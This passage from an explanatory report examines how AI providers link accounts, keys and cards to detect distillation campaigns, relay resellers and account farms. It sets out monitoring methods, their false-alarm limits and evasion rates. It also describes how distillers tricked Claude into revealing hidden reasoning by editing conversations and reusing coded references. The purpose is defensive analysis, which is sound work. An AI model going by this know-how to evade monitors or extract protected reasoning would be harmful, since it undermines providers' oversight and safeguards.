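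A device fingerprint is harder to throw away. The site computes it from details that the browser reveals, such as the software version, screen size and installed fonts, so the visitor has nothing to delete. But a browser update can change the fingerprint overnight, and a determined attacker can alter the details on purpose. Two phones of the same model with the same settings may also look alike. Such overlap is more likely with agents, since companies often run them on rented servers that start from identical software.

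Fingerprints are therefore more useful for linking accounts than for holding a tally. *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, treats several accounts sharing one browser fingerprint as a warning sign, along with reused phone numbers and payment methods.

### What an account costs

Registration is the first step at which a provider can make a new identity significantly harder to get. Many services text new customers a code to type in, which ties the account to a phone number. In response, a market has grown in which sellers keep thousands of SIM cards and receive the codes for buyers.

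The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks prices in this market for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, over the year to July 2025 a verification cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number, $3.24 with an Australian one, $0.26 with an American one, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID.

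A provider benefits from the higher price of Japanese phone numbers only if attackers have to use them. The 112 identities in the earlier splitting example would cost $552 with Japanese numbers but about $11 with British ones, so attackers will mostly use British numbers if the provider accepts both.

Prices before elections support this. In the month before a national election, the price of a verification in that country rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. Both apps display the user's phone number, so a foreign number would expose an influence campaign. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can pass as local in another.

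The list price doesn't include the cost of failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the kind of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms have learned to recognise many of them, while a number from a physical SIM looks like any other customer's. At the average American price, a buyer who paid for every attempt and succeeded 21% of the time would spend about $1.24 per account.

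Governments can also affect the supply of phone numbers. By September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers because of a new law against registering accounts for third parties, though sellers in Russia still supplied numbers from other countries. The United Kingdom banned SIM farms in April 2025, too late for the average British price to be good evidence of the ban's effect.

These prices are all for social networks, shops and similar apps, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of an account with an AI provider. They also cover only the phone check, and a deposit or government-issued document requirement would raise the price.

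### Rotating and lending accounts

Hou and colleagues searched GitHub for code projects that take the access a free AI account gives through a company's website or app and turn it into an interface that other software can call. They learned what to look for from 100 projects they had found by hand, then screened about 5,000 more. The final set had 513 projects drawing on 64 AI services, and 93% of the projects dated from 2026.

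Of the 1,588 code paths traced in these projects, each running from an incoming request to an AI service and back, 304 (19.1%) selected among accounts or rotated them. An operator who loads several accounts into such a program can use several free allowances, and any suspicion the requests arouse is also divided among the accounts.

This finding covers published code and does not measure how much anyone uses it. The median project had one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark, while the ten most popular had 89% of all the stars. The 19.1% is a share of paths within projects that the researchers chose because they repackage free access. It is not the share of AI users who rotate accounts, or even of projects that do.

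The study also found that accounts were often lent. On 298 paths the software imported or stored login credentials, compared with 112 on which it handled the login itself. Once an operator has stored the credentials, many people can send requests through the account without seeing its password, and the provider records everything they do against the account holder.

Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could obtain, 48 restricted account sharing, but only 35 restricted using multiple accounts or repeatedly claiming free offers. At the other 27, a customer with ten accounts may not be breaking any rule about accounts, which weakens the case for treating the number of accounts as suspicious in itself.

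Hou and colleagues cite an analysis in which Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, gives a later Stripe figure that is more than twice as high, linking more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to such abuse. It is hard to say how much of the difference is growth, because "linked to" may be a looser standard than "suspected", and Stripe elsewhere describes the one in six as registrations by bad actors it already knew. Stripe also has a reason to prefer the larger number, because it sells a product that detects this kind of fraud. Even at 7.4%, a provider with 100,000 new accounts would have 7,400 that it could not safely count as separate people.

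When a provider closes a free account, the holder loses only the unused allowance. A paying customer with a long record has more to lose, so an account holds a tally better for established customers than for newcomers.

### When a thief has the key

An API key is free to replace and usually works until somebody revokes it. Its main weakness is that anyone with a copy can use it. Companies have to store keys where their software can read them, and some choose places that are also open to strangers. One criminal described in Anthropic's September 2026 report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

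The same report describes a theft in which the key's owner may not have been careless. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took their targets' AI keys from the targets' software vendors. An attacker then used one of these keys for about three weeks against other organisations. The attacks included a break-in at a French retail chain and an attempt to find weaknesses in an identity platform.

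During those weeks the provider was receiving an attacker's requests under a victim's name. Any tally against the key or its account would have grown with each attack. A ban would have cut off the company whose key was stolen, and the attacker could have moved on to another stolen key.

If the software company in the running example lost its key this way, the thief's requests would mix with those of its 200 users. The user identifiers that providers ask for would not reliably separate them, because the thief could leave that field empty or make something up. A sudden change in the source address or the kind of work is a better sign of theft, though a company that has just started using agents may show the same change.

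Revoking the key is a sensible first response because it shuts out the thief and causes an honest owner little trouble. The provider must then decide whether to reset the tally. Resetting it with every new key would let a guilty customer clear a high tally by reporting a theft, but keeping it on the account would leave the thief's acts counted against the victim. Recording each flag against both the key and the account avoids most of this difficulty, since the provider can later subtract one key's flags from the account if the evidence of theft is convincing.

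### Payment cards as an anchor

A payment card can connect accounts that otherwise look separate. It usually lasts for years, and a bank has checked the identity of an ordinary card's holder. Stripe gives merchants an example rule that blocks an attempt when more than three customers have used the same card with the same coupon. A person who opens a fourth account then needs another card as well as another phone number.

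Prepaid cards make payment cards less reliable for keeping a tally, and Stripe names them as a common tool for abusing free trials. Stolen cards are a worse problem because they direct suspicion at an innocent cardholder. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran an online shop for stolen card records that included the cardholders' personal details. A card can also group too many people together, since a company may pay for dozens of employees' accounts with one card. Free accounts that never required a card can't be linked this way.

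None of these identifiers passes all five tests:

| Identifier | Price of another | How long it lasts | Who shares it | Theft and lending | What a ban costs the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 address | Next to nothing through a proxy service | A day to many months | One household, or thousands of a carrier's customers | Proxy services rent out home connections | Little for a proxy user, much more for the household |
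| IPv6 address | Free within the customer's own block | Often less than a day | Usually one device | Proxy services can rent these out too | Almost nothing |
| Session or cookie | Free | Until it expires or the visitor deletes it | Usually one person | Thieves copy login tokens | Nothing if anonymous, a new login if not |
| Device fingerprint | Some effort | Until the software or settings change | One device, or many identical ones | An attacker can imitate one | Little |
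| API key | Free to the account holder | Until someone revokes it | One person to hundreds | Anyone with a copy can use it | Little if the account stays open |
| Free account | Roughly $0.10 to $5 for the phone check | Until the holder or provider closes it | One person, or everyone behind a relay | Holders lend them through relays | The remaining free allowance |
| Paid account with a long record | Fees, plus months of legitimate use | Often years | One person to a whole company | Valuable to thieves | The service, any balance and the record |
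| Payment card | Low if prepaid or stolen, otherwise a new bank card | Usually years | One person, a family or a company | Criminals sell stolen card details | The trouble of getting another card |

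## How have networks of accounts been used to misuse AI services?

Most public evidence about large networks of accounts comes from cases of illicit distillation, the covert training of one model on another's answers. Distillation takes a huge number of answers, so distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

TechInformed reported that on 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "new, obfuscated methods" for avoiding detection, including the use of third-party services to hide where its accounts came from. The same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to draw out the reasoning of Gemini models.

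Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers bought access from relays, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, but others replaced them, within hours according to Just Security.

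In April the White House made a similar accusation. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, which refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

Anthropic gave a fuller description in September, covering campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba's first pool had nearly 5,000 accounts, set up with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Some accounts in these pools had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a tally of suspicion for one of those accounts would have combined the conduct of competing companies.

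### How much each account did

The campaigns differed widely in how many exchanges they put through each account:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, February report | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Not stated | About 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | One day | About 860 | About 860 |
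| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 56 | About 6 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | Ten days | About 2,800 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 270 | About 13 |

The Zhipu row is based on the assumption that all the exchanges Anthropic counted in one data-cleaning system went through the 273 accounts. The averages also hide variation. According to the February report, Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account.

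A provider could hardly catch Moonshot's relay by limiting requests per account, because many ordinary customers make more than six requests a day and a limit that low would stop them too. Alibaba's accounts were far busier, but 860 requests a day is still modest for a business. The software company in the running example would exceed that if each of its 200 users made five requests a day.

Scoring the content of requests helps only if each account makes enough of them. With the rates from the earlier illustration (2% of a wrongdoer's requests look suspicious, compared with 1% of an innocent customer's), each request adds about 0.004 to a wrongdoer's tally on average. An account with 56 requests would have a tally of about 0.2, and one with 670 would have 2.6, both below the threshold of 6.8. Zhipu's accounts would average 11, and most would cross the threshold. If the provider could combine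 all 300,000 of the relay's requests into one tally, it would exceed 1,000.

Even these figures overstate how well a per-account tally would work against Moonshot, because Moonshot was relaying genuine questions from its own customers. The customers had asked for Moonshot's model, Kimi, and Moonshot had silently forwarded their requests to Claude. The text of a typical request may have contained almost nothing suspicious.

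In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Such a prompt becomes evidence of distillation when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider has to link the accounts, or at least compare them, to see that pattern.

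### How the reseller market works

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which creates a market for resellers. A reseller runs a relay, which sellers and buyers call a "transfer station". The reseller assembles a pool of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and may add API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Customers pay the reseller and send it their requests, and the reseller forwards each one through an account in the pool and returns the answer. The model provider sees the account but not the customer's identity, which stays with the reseller.

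Many resellers also keep copies of the exchanges that pass through them, without telling the customer, and sell the transcripts to developers that want training data. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought such transcripts from data vendors. A buyer can obtain Claude's answers this way without sending Claude any requests, so the buyer won't appear in any tally the provider keeps on accounts.

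Some companies fill several of these roles. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax built it to harvest exchanges. Moonshot and DeepSeek gathered data by forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and saving at least some of the answers. DeepSeek chose whose requests to forward partly by looking for text that identified programming tools such as Claude Code.

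Relays mix innocent people's requests with a distillation campaign both to make money and to hide the campaign. A reseller with spare capacity on its accounts earns more by selling access to everyone who wants it. The extra traffic also makes the campaign harder to pick out, and Anthropic believes the relay with 20,000 accounts mixed its traffic for this reason. Developers can also learn from the innocent requests what real users ask for. Xiaomi saved sessions between its MiMo models and their users, then replayed them through Claude to produce better training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model to attract the developers whose sessions it wanted.

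Users whose data was exposed seldom had any way of finding out. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company used what appeared to be Kimi to build an internal system, and exposed working passwords and code to both Moonshot and Anthropic. Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, many of whom had reached MiMo through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic found no sign that the sessions included Americans' data.

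A relay can also put different kinds of customers behind a single account. Anthropic investigated one account because someone had used it to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had spent about an hour on the grant application.

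Relays are also used for ordinary fraud. A Chinese studio used them to run more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude personas posing as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent roughly 2.4 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio rotated its access through resellers and a collection of organisations registered with Anthropic, which were also disposable, even though an organisation seems more durable than an account.

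### Spreading across providers

The American government's most detailed public statement on distillation by Chinese companies is a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) and date their campaigns to late 2024 or later. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about them.

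According to the agencies, the companies reached Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through the developers' own APIs, through cloud platforms that resell the models, and through aggregators, which offer many models through one connection and strip out information about the user. If a developer blocked one path, the companies' software automatically switched to another. When a company divides its requests among four developers and several cloud platforms, each has only part of the evidence, much as each account shows only part of it when a company uses many accounts within one service. The agencies therefore ask developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare the activity they observe.

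They also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than their price would suggest. The second sign matters because distillers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. Both signs would help against accounts as busy as Alibaba's, but an account in Moonshot's relay, at six requests a day, would probably show neither.

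Another recommendation is for developers to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. The advantage over a ban is that the distiller may not notice, and so may not move to a new account. But a relay's innocent customers would also receive the altered answers, and would be even less likely to notice than the distiller.

### Disputes over scale and harm

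The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Anthropic's two reports contain no replies from the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its figures against the underlying logs. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, in some cases by tracing requests to particular employees. The agencies' list overlaps heavily with Anthropic's, which is some corroboration, though the agencies may have relied partly on data from the same American developers.

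The advisory has errors that should lower confidence in its details. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 had already come out in January. Either the dates are wrong or the list combines several periods.

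Distillation also has legitimate uses. Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that the technique is "not inherently nefarious" (Toner, 2026). Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and academics commonly distil commercial models in their research. Anthropic and the agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, but object to its use covertly, at scale and without permission. A provider that treated every request useful for training as suspicious would penalise a lot of ordinary research.

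The totals probably overstate how much training data the companies collected, because an exchange with a fraudulent account is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up data it had already gathered. Moonshot's relay was answering customers, and Anthropic can say only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude for help with its research. All of this still broke Anthropic's rules, and a provider might reasonably count every exchange toward a ban.

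It is harder to establish how much the distillers gained. The agencies describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development. That is a strong claim about DeepSeek if judged by Anthropic's February report, which counted 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges, less than 1% of the report's total. By July, DeepSeek's activity had risen to over 12 million exchanges in two weeks. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if few of the exchanges concerned those subjects.

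Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since the accused companies are competitors, and it cites distillation as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. But it was being paid for at least some of this traffic, and a company that did not believe the threat was real would have a financial reason to keep that revenue.

### What enforcement had achieved by October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the reduction is measured in reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that make up the working Claude writes before it answers. Distillers value this working because a model trained on it can learn how to reach an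 answer as well as the answer itself.

The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. 许 also reports that a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning had a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and that the company had given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing traffic that amounted to trillions of tokens.

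Banning an account removes only that account, and the network recovers when the reseller replaces it, whereas a change to the model or API affects many accounts at once, including ones the provider has never suspected.

Until the summer, bans alone did not stop distillers for long. Alibaba had a second pool of accounts, and the relays in the February report replaced the accounts they lost. Bans had a similarly short effect outside distillation. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

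Faster bans make replacing accounts more expensive. At Alibaba's peak pace, an account would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours. If Anthropic had banned every account after two hours, Alibaba would have needed 42,000 new ones a day to keep up 3 million exchanges a day. Verifying them by phone at the prices given earlier would cost $4,200 a day with British numbers or about $207,000 with Japanese ones, excluding cards and proxies. Only some of the actual bans were this quick, and a provider has much less to detect in the first two hours if an account makes only six requests a day.

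The product changes closed some of the ways to obtain Claude's reasoning. Anthropic had already stopped showing the full text on newer models. It instead returned a summary and a coded reference that lets Claude pick up its earlier reasoning in a later request. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could save the reference, open a new session and get Claude to turn it back into the full text. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can now use the model's reasoning from it, so a reference saved under one registration doesn't work for the others in a pool.

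Distillers had also been editing the earlier part of a conversation to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning. With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot do this. Switching between new accounts does not get around the restriction, because it applies to all of them. But older accounts are exempt, which presumably makes them more valuable to resellers and thieves.

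The classifier blocks suspicious requests from any account, and Anthropic also considers what it blocks when making decisions about particular accounts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so a distiller pays for failed attempts. When Anthropic sees signs of resale, it may require the account holder to verify their identity.

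A false-positive rate of 0.1% is low for one person but matters more for a shared account. If the software company's 200 users and their agents send 10,000 requests a day, and the rate applies to each request, the classifier could wrongly block up to ten a day. The company would pay for those requests. If Anthropic also counted each one as a flag against the API key, the key could reach a threshold of ten in a day.

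The reduction of 90 to 99% comes from all these methods together, so the bans' share of it is unknown. The product changes were probably responsible for most of it, because they directly affect what Anthropic measured, the amount of reasoning that distillers extract, whereas Alibaba had been able to resume from another pool after earlier bans. This is an inference, since the bans were also getting faster during the same period.

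The measure also doesn't cover the summaries and final answers that distillers can still collect when they can no longer get the full reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, as 许 reports, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another, and that evaluators who don't specify the attacker may overestimate it.

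Some of the activity may also have moved elsewhere. Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. 许 reports that Anthropic urged other developers, platforms and inference providers to build similar defences, because distillers can otherwise turn to whichever model is least protected.

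## Can a provider tell that separate accounts belong to one actor?

Suppose the user in the running example gives each of the eight subagents its own account with the model provider. If the provider can infer that the eight accounts belong together, it can keep one tally for all of them instead of eight small ones. The inferred group is then itself a principal.

Such a group can outlast its accounts, since the provider can add each replacement to the same tally once it links that account to the group. But nobody registers as a group, so the provider has to estimate which accounts belong to it. Any account it includes by mistake accumulates suspicion for what strangers did.

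### Shared cards, addresses and devices

The most direct links come from registration and login records. A provider can connect two accounts that have used the same payment card, IP address or device fingerprint, and treat all the accounts it can reach through such connections as one group. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, then A and C are in the same group even though they share neither.

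How strongly a match suggests that two accounts belong to one actor depends on how often unrelated accounts match by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so if unrelated accounts share some detail only once in a million pairs, the provider will find about 500,000 false matches. Requiring a second, independent match of the same rarity would bring the expected number below one, but matches are seldom independent. A family, for example, may share a card, an address and a tablet. If a carrier gives thousands of customers the same IP address, the provider could also mistakenly group them all together.

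In February, Anthropic described some of the evidence behind its attributions. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, though its use of several types of account made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. According to Anthropic's September report, the operator of the relay account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

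Anthropic now tries to attribute a relay's suspicious activity to a specific organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time, so that it can act against the whole operation. Linking the accounts isn't enough for this, because a relay's cards, email addresses and proxies lead to the reseller and may reveal little about its customers. Payment records alone might have put Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in one group, because they shared some accounts. The content of the requests was a better clue to the customer, because Alibaba's software inserted the same instruction into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

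Each kind of evidence tends to lead to a different party:

| Evidence | Whom it tends to identify | Innocent accounts that can match |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card, device or login address | Whoever opened or runs the accounts | Families, colleagues, customers behind one carrier address |
| Content of requests | Whoever wants the answers | Students with the same homework, companies running the same test |
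| Timing of requests | Whoever runs the software that sends them | A company that spreads one queue of work over several keys |

A provider can combine evidence of similar content with evidence of links between accounts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes detectors for social networks that look for accounts with similar posts that are also close together in the follower network. A model provider's customers do not follow one another, but shared cards and devices could link their accounts instead. The paper also describes a method for detecting sudden changes in an account's writing style, which may mean that its owner has sold it. A provider should therefore be ready to remove an account from a group when the evidence suggests a new owner.

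*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classes statistical detection of Sybil clusters as a recovery measure. Its foundational controls are limiting each person to one root credential and binding every agent to a person. On that view, a provider needs to infer which accounts belong to one actor mainly because it did not establish who its customers were at the start.

### What the accounts ask

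An actor with enough separate cards, addresses and devices may leave no such links. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* examines what a provider can still learn from the requests alone. Khilar, the independent researcher who wrote it, used WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, and treated each hashed IP address as an account. Khilar added 50 colluding accounts to each week's traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 requests a week, or about 33 each, which was typical for an account in the log.

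The monitor converts every request into a list of numbers that represents its topic, and combines each account's lists into a fingerprint. It then compares the fingerprints with traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a subject everyone has been asking about doesn't look unusual. It searches for accounts that deviate from normal in the same direction. Finally, it scores the most coherent group and raises an alarm if the score is higher than almost all the scores from past weeks.

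Khilar designed the monitor on one part of the log, then froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks. When the colluders sent questions from a ready-made collection of maths problems, three versions of the monitor caught them in 86 to 100% of those weeks. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none in the weeks used for design. One version also caught 50 to 96% of campaigns that mixed ordinary requests with the maths problems, while the other two caught none. False alarms occurred in about 2% of weeks, twice Khilar's target.

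An alarm identified only part of a campaign. In the development tests, one version identified just 12 to 31% of the 50 colluders, or about six to fifteen accounts, though 94 to 100% of the accounts it identified were colluders.

The colluders were also a much larger share of the accounts than they would be at a real provider. They made up at least 14% in the development and main later tests. Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably at shares of 2.5% or below while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. At a provider with a million active accounts, a single campaign would need 25,000 accounts to reach 2.5%, which is about as many as the three developers in Anthropic's February report used combined.

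The monitor failed at low shares mainly because it could not find the colluders' accounts. Even in Khilar's largest populations, the colluders as a group would have scored above the threshold, but the monitor selected other accounts to score. A provider that already knows some of the colluders has an easier task. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96 to 100% of the total, although it was also given the campaign's size and the threshold was set with hindsight. Card or device links could provide those first accounts.

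Escaping the monitor made a campaign's answers less useful for training in these tests. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 requests, an easily detected campaign raised the model's score on a school maths test by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. This result comes from one small model and one subject, and it may not apply to relays, which get a constant supply of natural requests from their own customers.

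### Why innocent groups set the limit

Khilar attributes most of these results to what the paper calls the benign-coordination barrier, which is that unrelated customers often act alike. For example, hundreds of students send the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group each week will therefore always find one, even if there is no campaign.

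The provider has to set its threshold above the scores of almost all these innocent groups. Suppose it gives each group a coordination score, and in 99 of the last 100 weeks the highest-scoring innocent group was below 7. If the provider accepts a false alarm in 1% of weeks, its threshold is 7. A campaign that scores 6 goes undetected, even if a typical set of unrelated accounts scores 1. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch the campaign, but the provider might then accuse an innocent group in 20 of every 100 weeks.

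A better scoring method helps only if it measures a difference between campaigns and innocent groups. Suppose that one week in ten contains an innocent group whose requests follow exactly the same pattern as a campaign's. Any test will flag such a group as often as it flags a campaign, so a test that catches half of all campaigns will raise false alarms in 5% of weeks. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the test can catch at most 10% of campaigns.

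The barrier depends only on how innocent customers behave, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. The barrier changes over time, so the provider needs to keep measuring it. By one measure, the coordination among innocent accounts roughly doubled between the two periods of the WildChat log. The past activity used to set the threshold can also include undetected campaigns, which make later campaigns look more normal.

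If campaigns differ even slightly from innocent traffic, a provider can let evidence accumulate by applying Wald's test to the group's weekly scores. Let a be the acceptable rate of false alarms, and D the average amount that one week of the campaign adds to the log-likelihood tally. Detection then takes about ln(1/a)/D weeks. With a = 0.01, the tally has to reach ln 100, or about 4.6. This takes about nine weeks if D is 0.5, and 46 weeks if the campaign looks more ordinary and D is only 0.1.

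At the pace of Moonshot's relay, a campaign would have sent about 1.9 million requests in nine weeks. The formula also assumes that the campaign continues unchanged and that each week's evidence is independent, so the real wait could be longer. A provider can instead act on a single week's evidence, but false alarms then accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 2% a week, the chance of at least one over 16 weeks is about one in four.

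Another approach doesn't require working out which accounts belong together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, took windows of 1,500 requests, which could come from any number of accounts, and measured how far the mix of requests differed from past innocent traffic. Their detector flagged 0.3% of innocent windows. It caught 59% of windows when attackers sent 5% of the requests, 93.7% when they sent 10%, and all of them when they sent 25% or more.

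These results are probably due partly to the test conditions. Liu and colleagues sampled their innocent windows from fixed collections of requests, which, unlike real traffic, did not change from week to week. When Khilar ran a version of their test on whole weeks of WildChat, it caught 60% of the maths campaigns and raised false alarms in 11.6% of innocent weeks, against a target of 1%.

A flagged window also doesn't show the provider which accounts to act against. Attackers might have sent only 5% of the requests in it, and other people the rest. The test is more useful for deciding when to start looking for linked accounts, or for checking a set of accounts that the provider has already linked in some other way.

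### Accounts that take turns

Timing can link accounts even when their requests have nothing in common. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looked for traces of the software that distributes a campaign's work among its API keys, using only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished.

Such software often runs a fixed number of workers, which are programs that send a request, wait for the full answer and then send another, often with a different key. If eight workers share 40 keys, at most eight requests can be in progress at once, and when one key falls idle, the worker that was using it soon starts a request on another. Unrelated customers do not coordinate in this way, so the number who are busy at once varies much more.

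Khilar measures the difference with an occupancy ratio, which is the variance of the total number of requests in progress divided by the sum of the variances for each key. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated keys. It is below 1 if the keys take turns, because one key becomes busy as another falls idle and the total hardly changes. It is above 1 if the keys tend to be busy at the same time.

Suppose each of the eight workers is busy 80% of the time and picks its keys at random. The total number of requests in progress then averages 6.4, with a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. The variances of the 40 separate keys add up to about 6.27, which would be the variance of the total if the keys belonged to unrelated customers. The actual variance is about a fifth of that.

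Khilar mainly proposes using its method to extend a list of suspects. The provider starts with a seed of a few accounts that another alarm has already flagged, then ranks all other accounts by how well their activity fits around the seed's. An account may rank highly because it tends to be busy when the seed is idle, or because its requests tend to start just after the seed's answers end. To choose between these measures, the provider hides each seed account in turn and checks which measure ranks it highest.

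For four kinds of pool, this method took 20% of a campaign's keys and ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. One test used 742 keys on a live server. Another added simulated campaigns to real traffic from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models, during hours when 1,611 to 3,069 accounts were active. The ranking was less accurate for some other ways of sharing keys, and for one it was no better than chance.

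The content monitor flagged 12 to 31% of a campaign's accounts, so its alarms could supply a seed of about the right size. Khilar has not shown this directly, because the content results come from the earlier paper, which used different traffic. A poor seed also lowers the AUC, which fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of the seed accounts were outsiders.

Even an accurate ranking can put innocent accounts near the top. In one test with 703 keys, the AUC was 0.97, so on average 3% of the unrelated keys, or about 20, ranked above a campaign key. When Khilar took as many keys from the top of the list as the campaign contained, 28% of those keys were unrelated. With the same AUC among 100,000 accounts, about 3,000 unrelated accounts would rank above the average campaign account.

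Without a seed, Khilar's method failed to find the simulated campaign in three separate hours of Chutes traffic. In one of those hours, it did find 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If the requests had gone to these accounts at random, the counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14, so one piece of software was almost certainly distributing requests to all 46 in turn. Khilar could not tell who ran the software and does not claim that it was abusive.

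A provider can confirm a suspected link by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second. If the same worker then sends its next request through another account, that request arrives late too. Because the provider made the random choices, it can calculate how often chance alone would produce the observed pattern. In two live tests with delays of 150 milliseconds, this method linked the two halves of several pools. None of the 50 groups of simulated independent users in either test produced a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

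Some campaigns have the same timing as independent customers, so any timing test that catches them will wrongly flag those customers just as often. But avoiding the tests can slow a campaign down. In simulations with tight usage limits and few workers, campaigns using the best evasion method ran at 55 to 61% of their normal speed. The slowdown was much smaller with either looser limits or more workers.

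### When the link is right and the accusation is wrong

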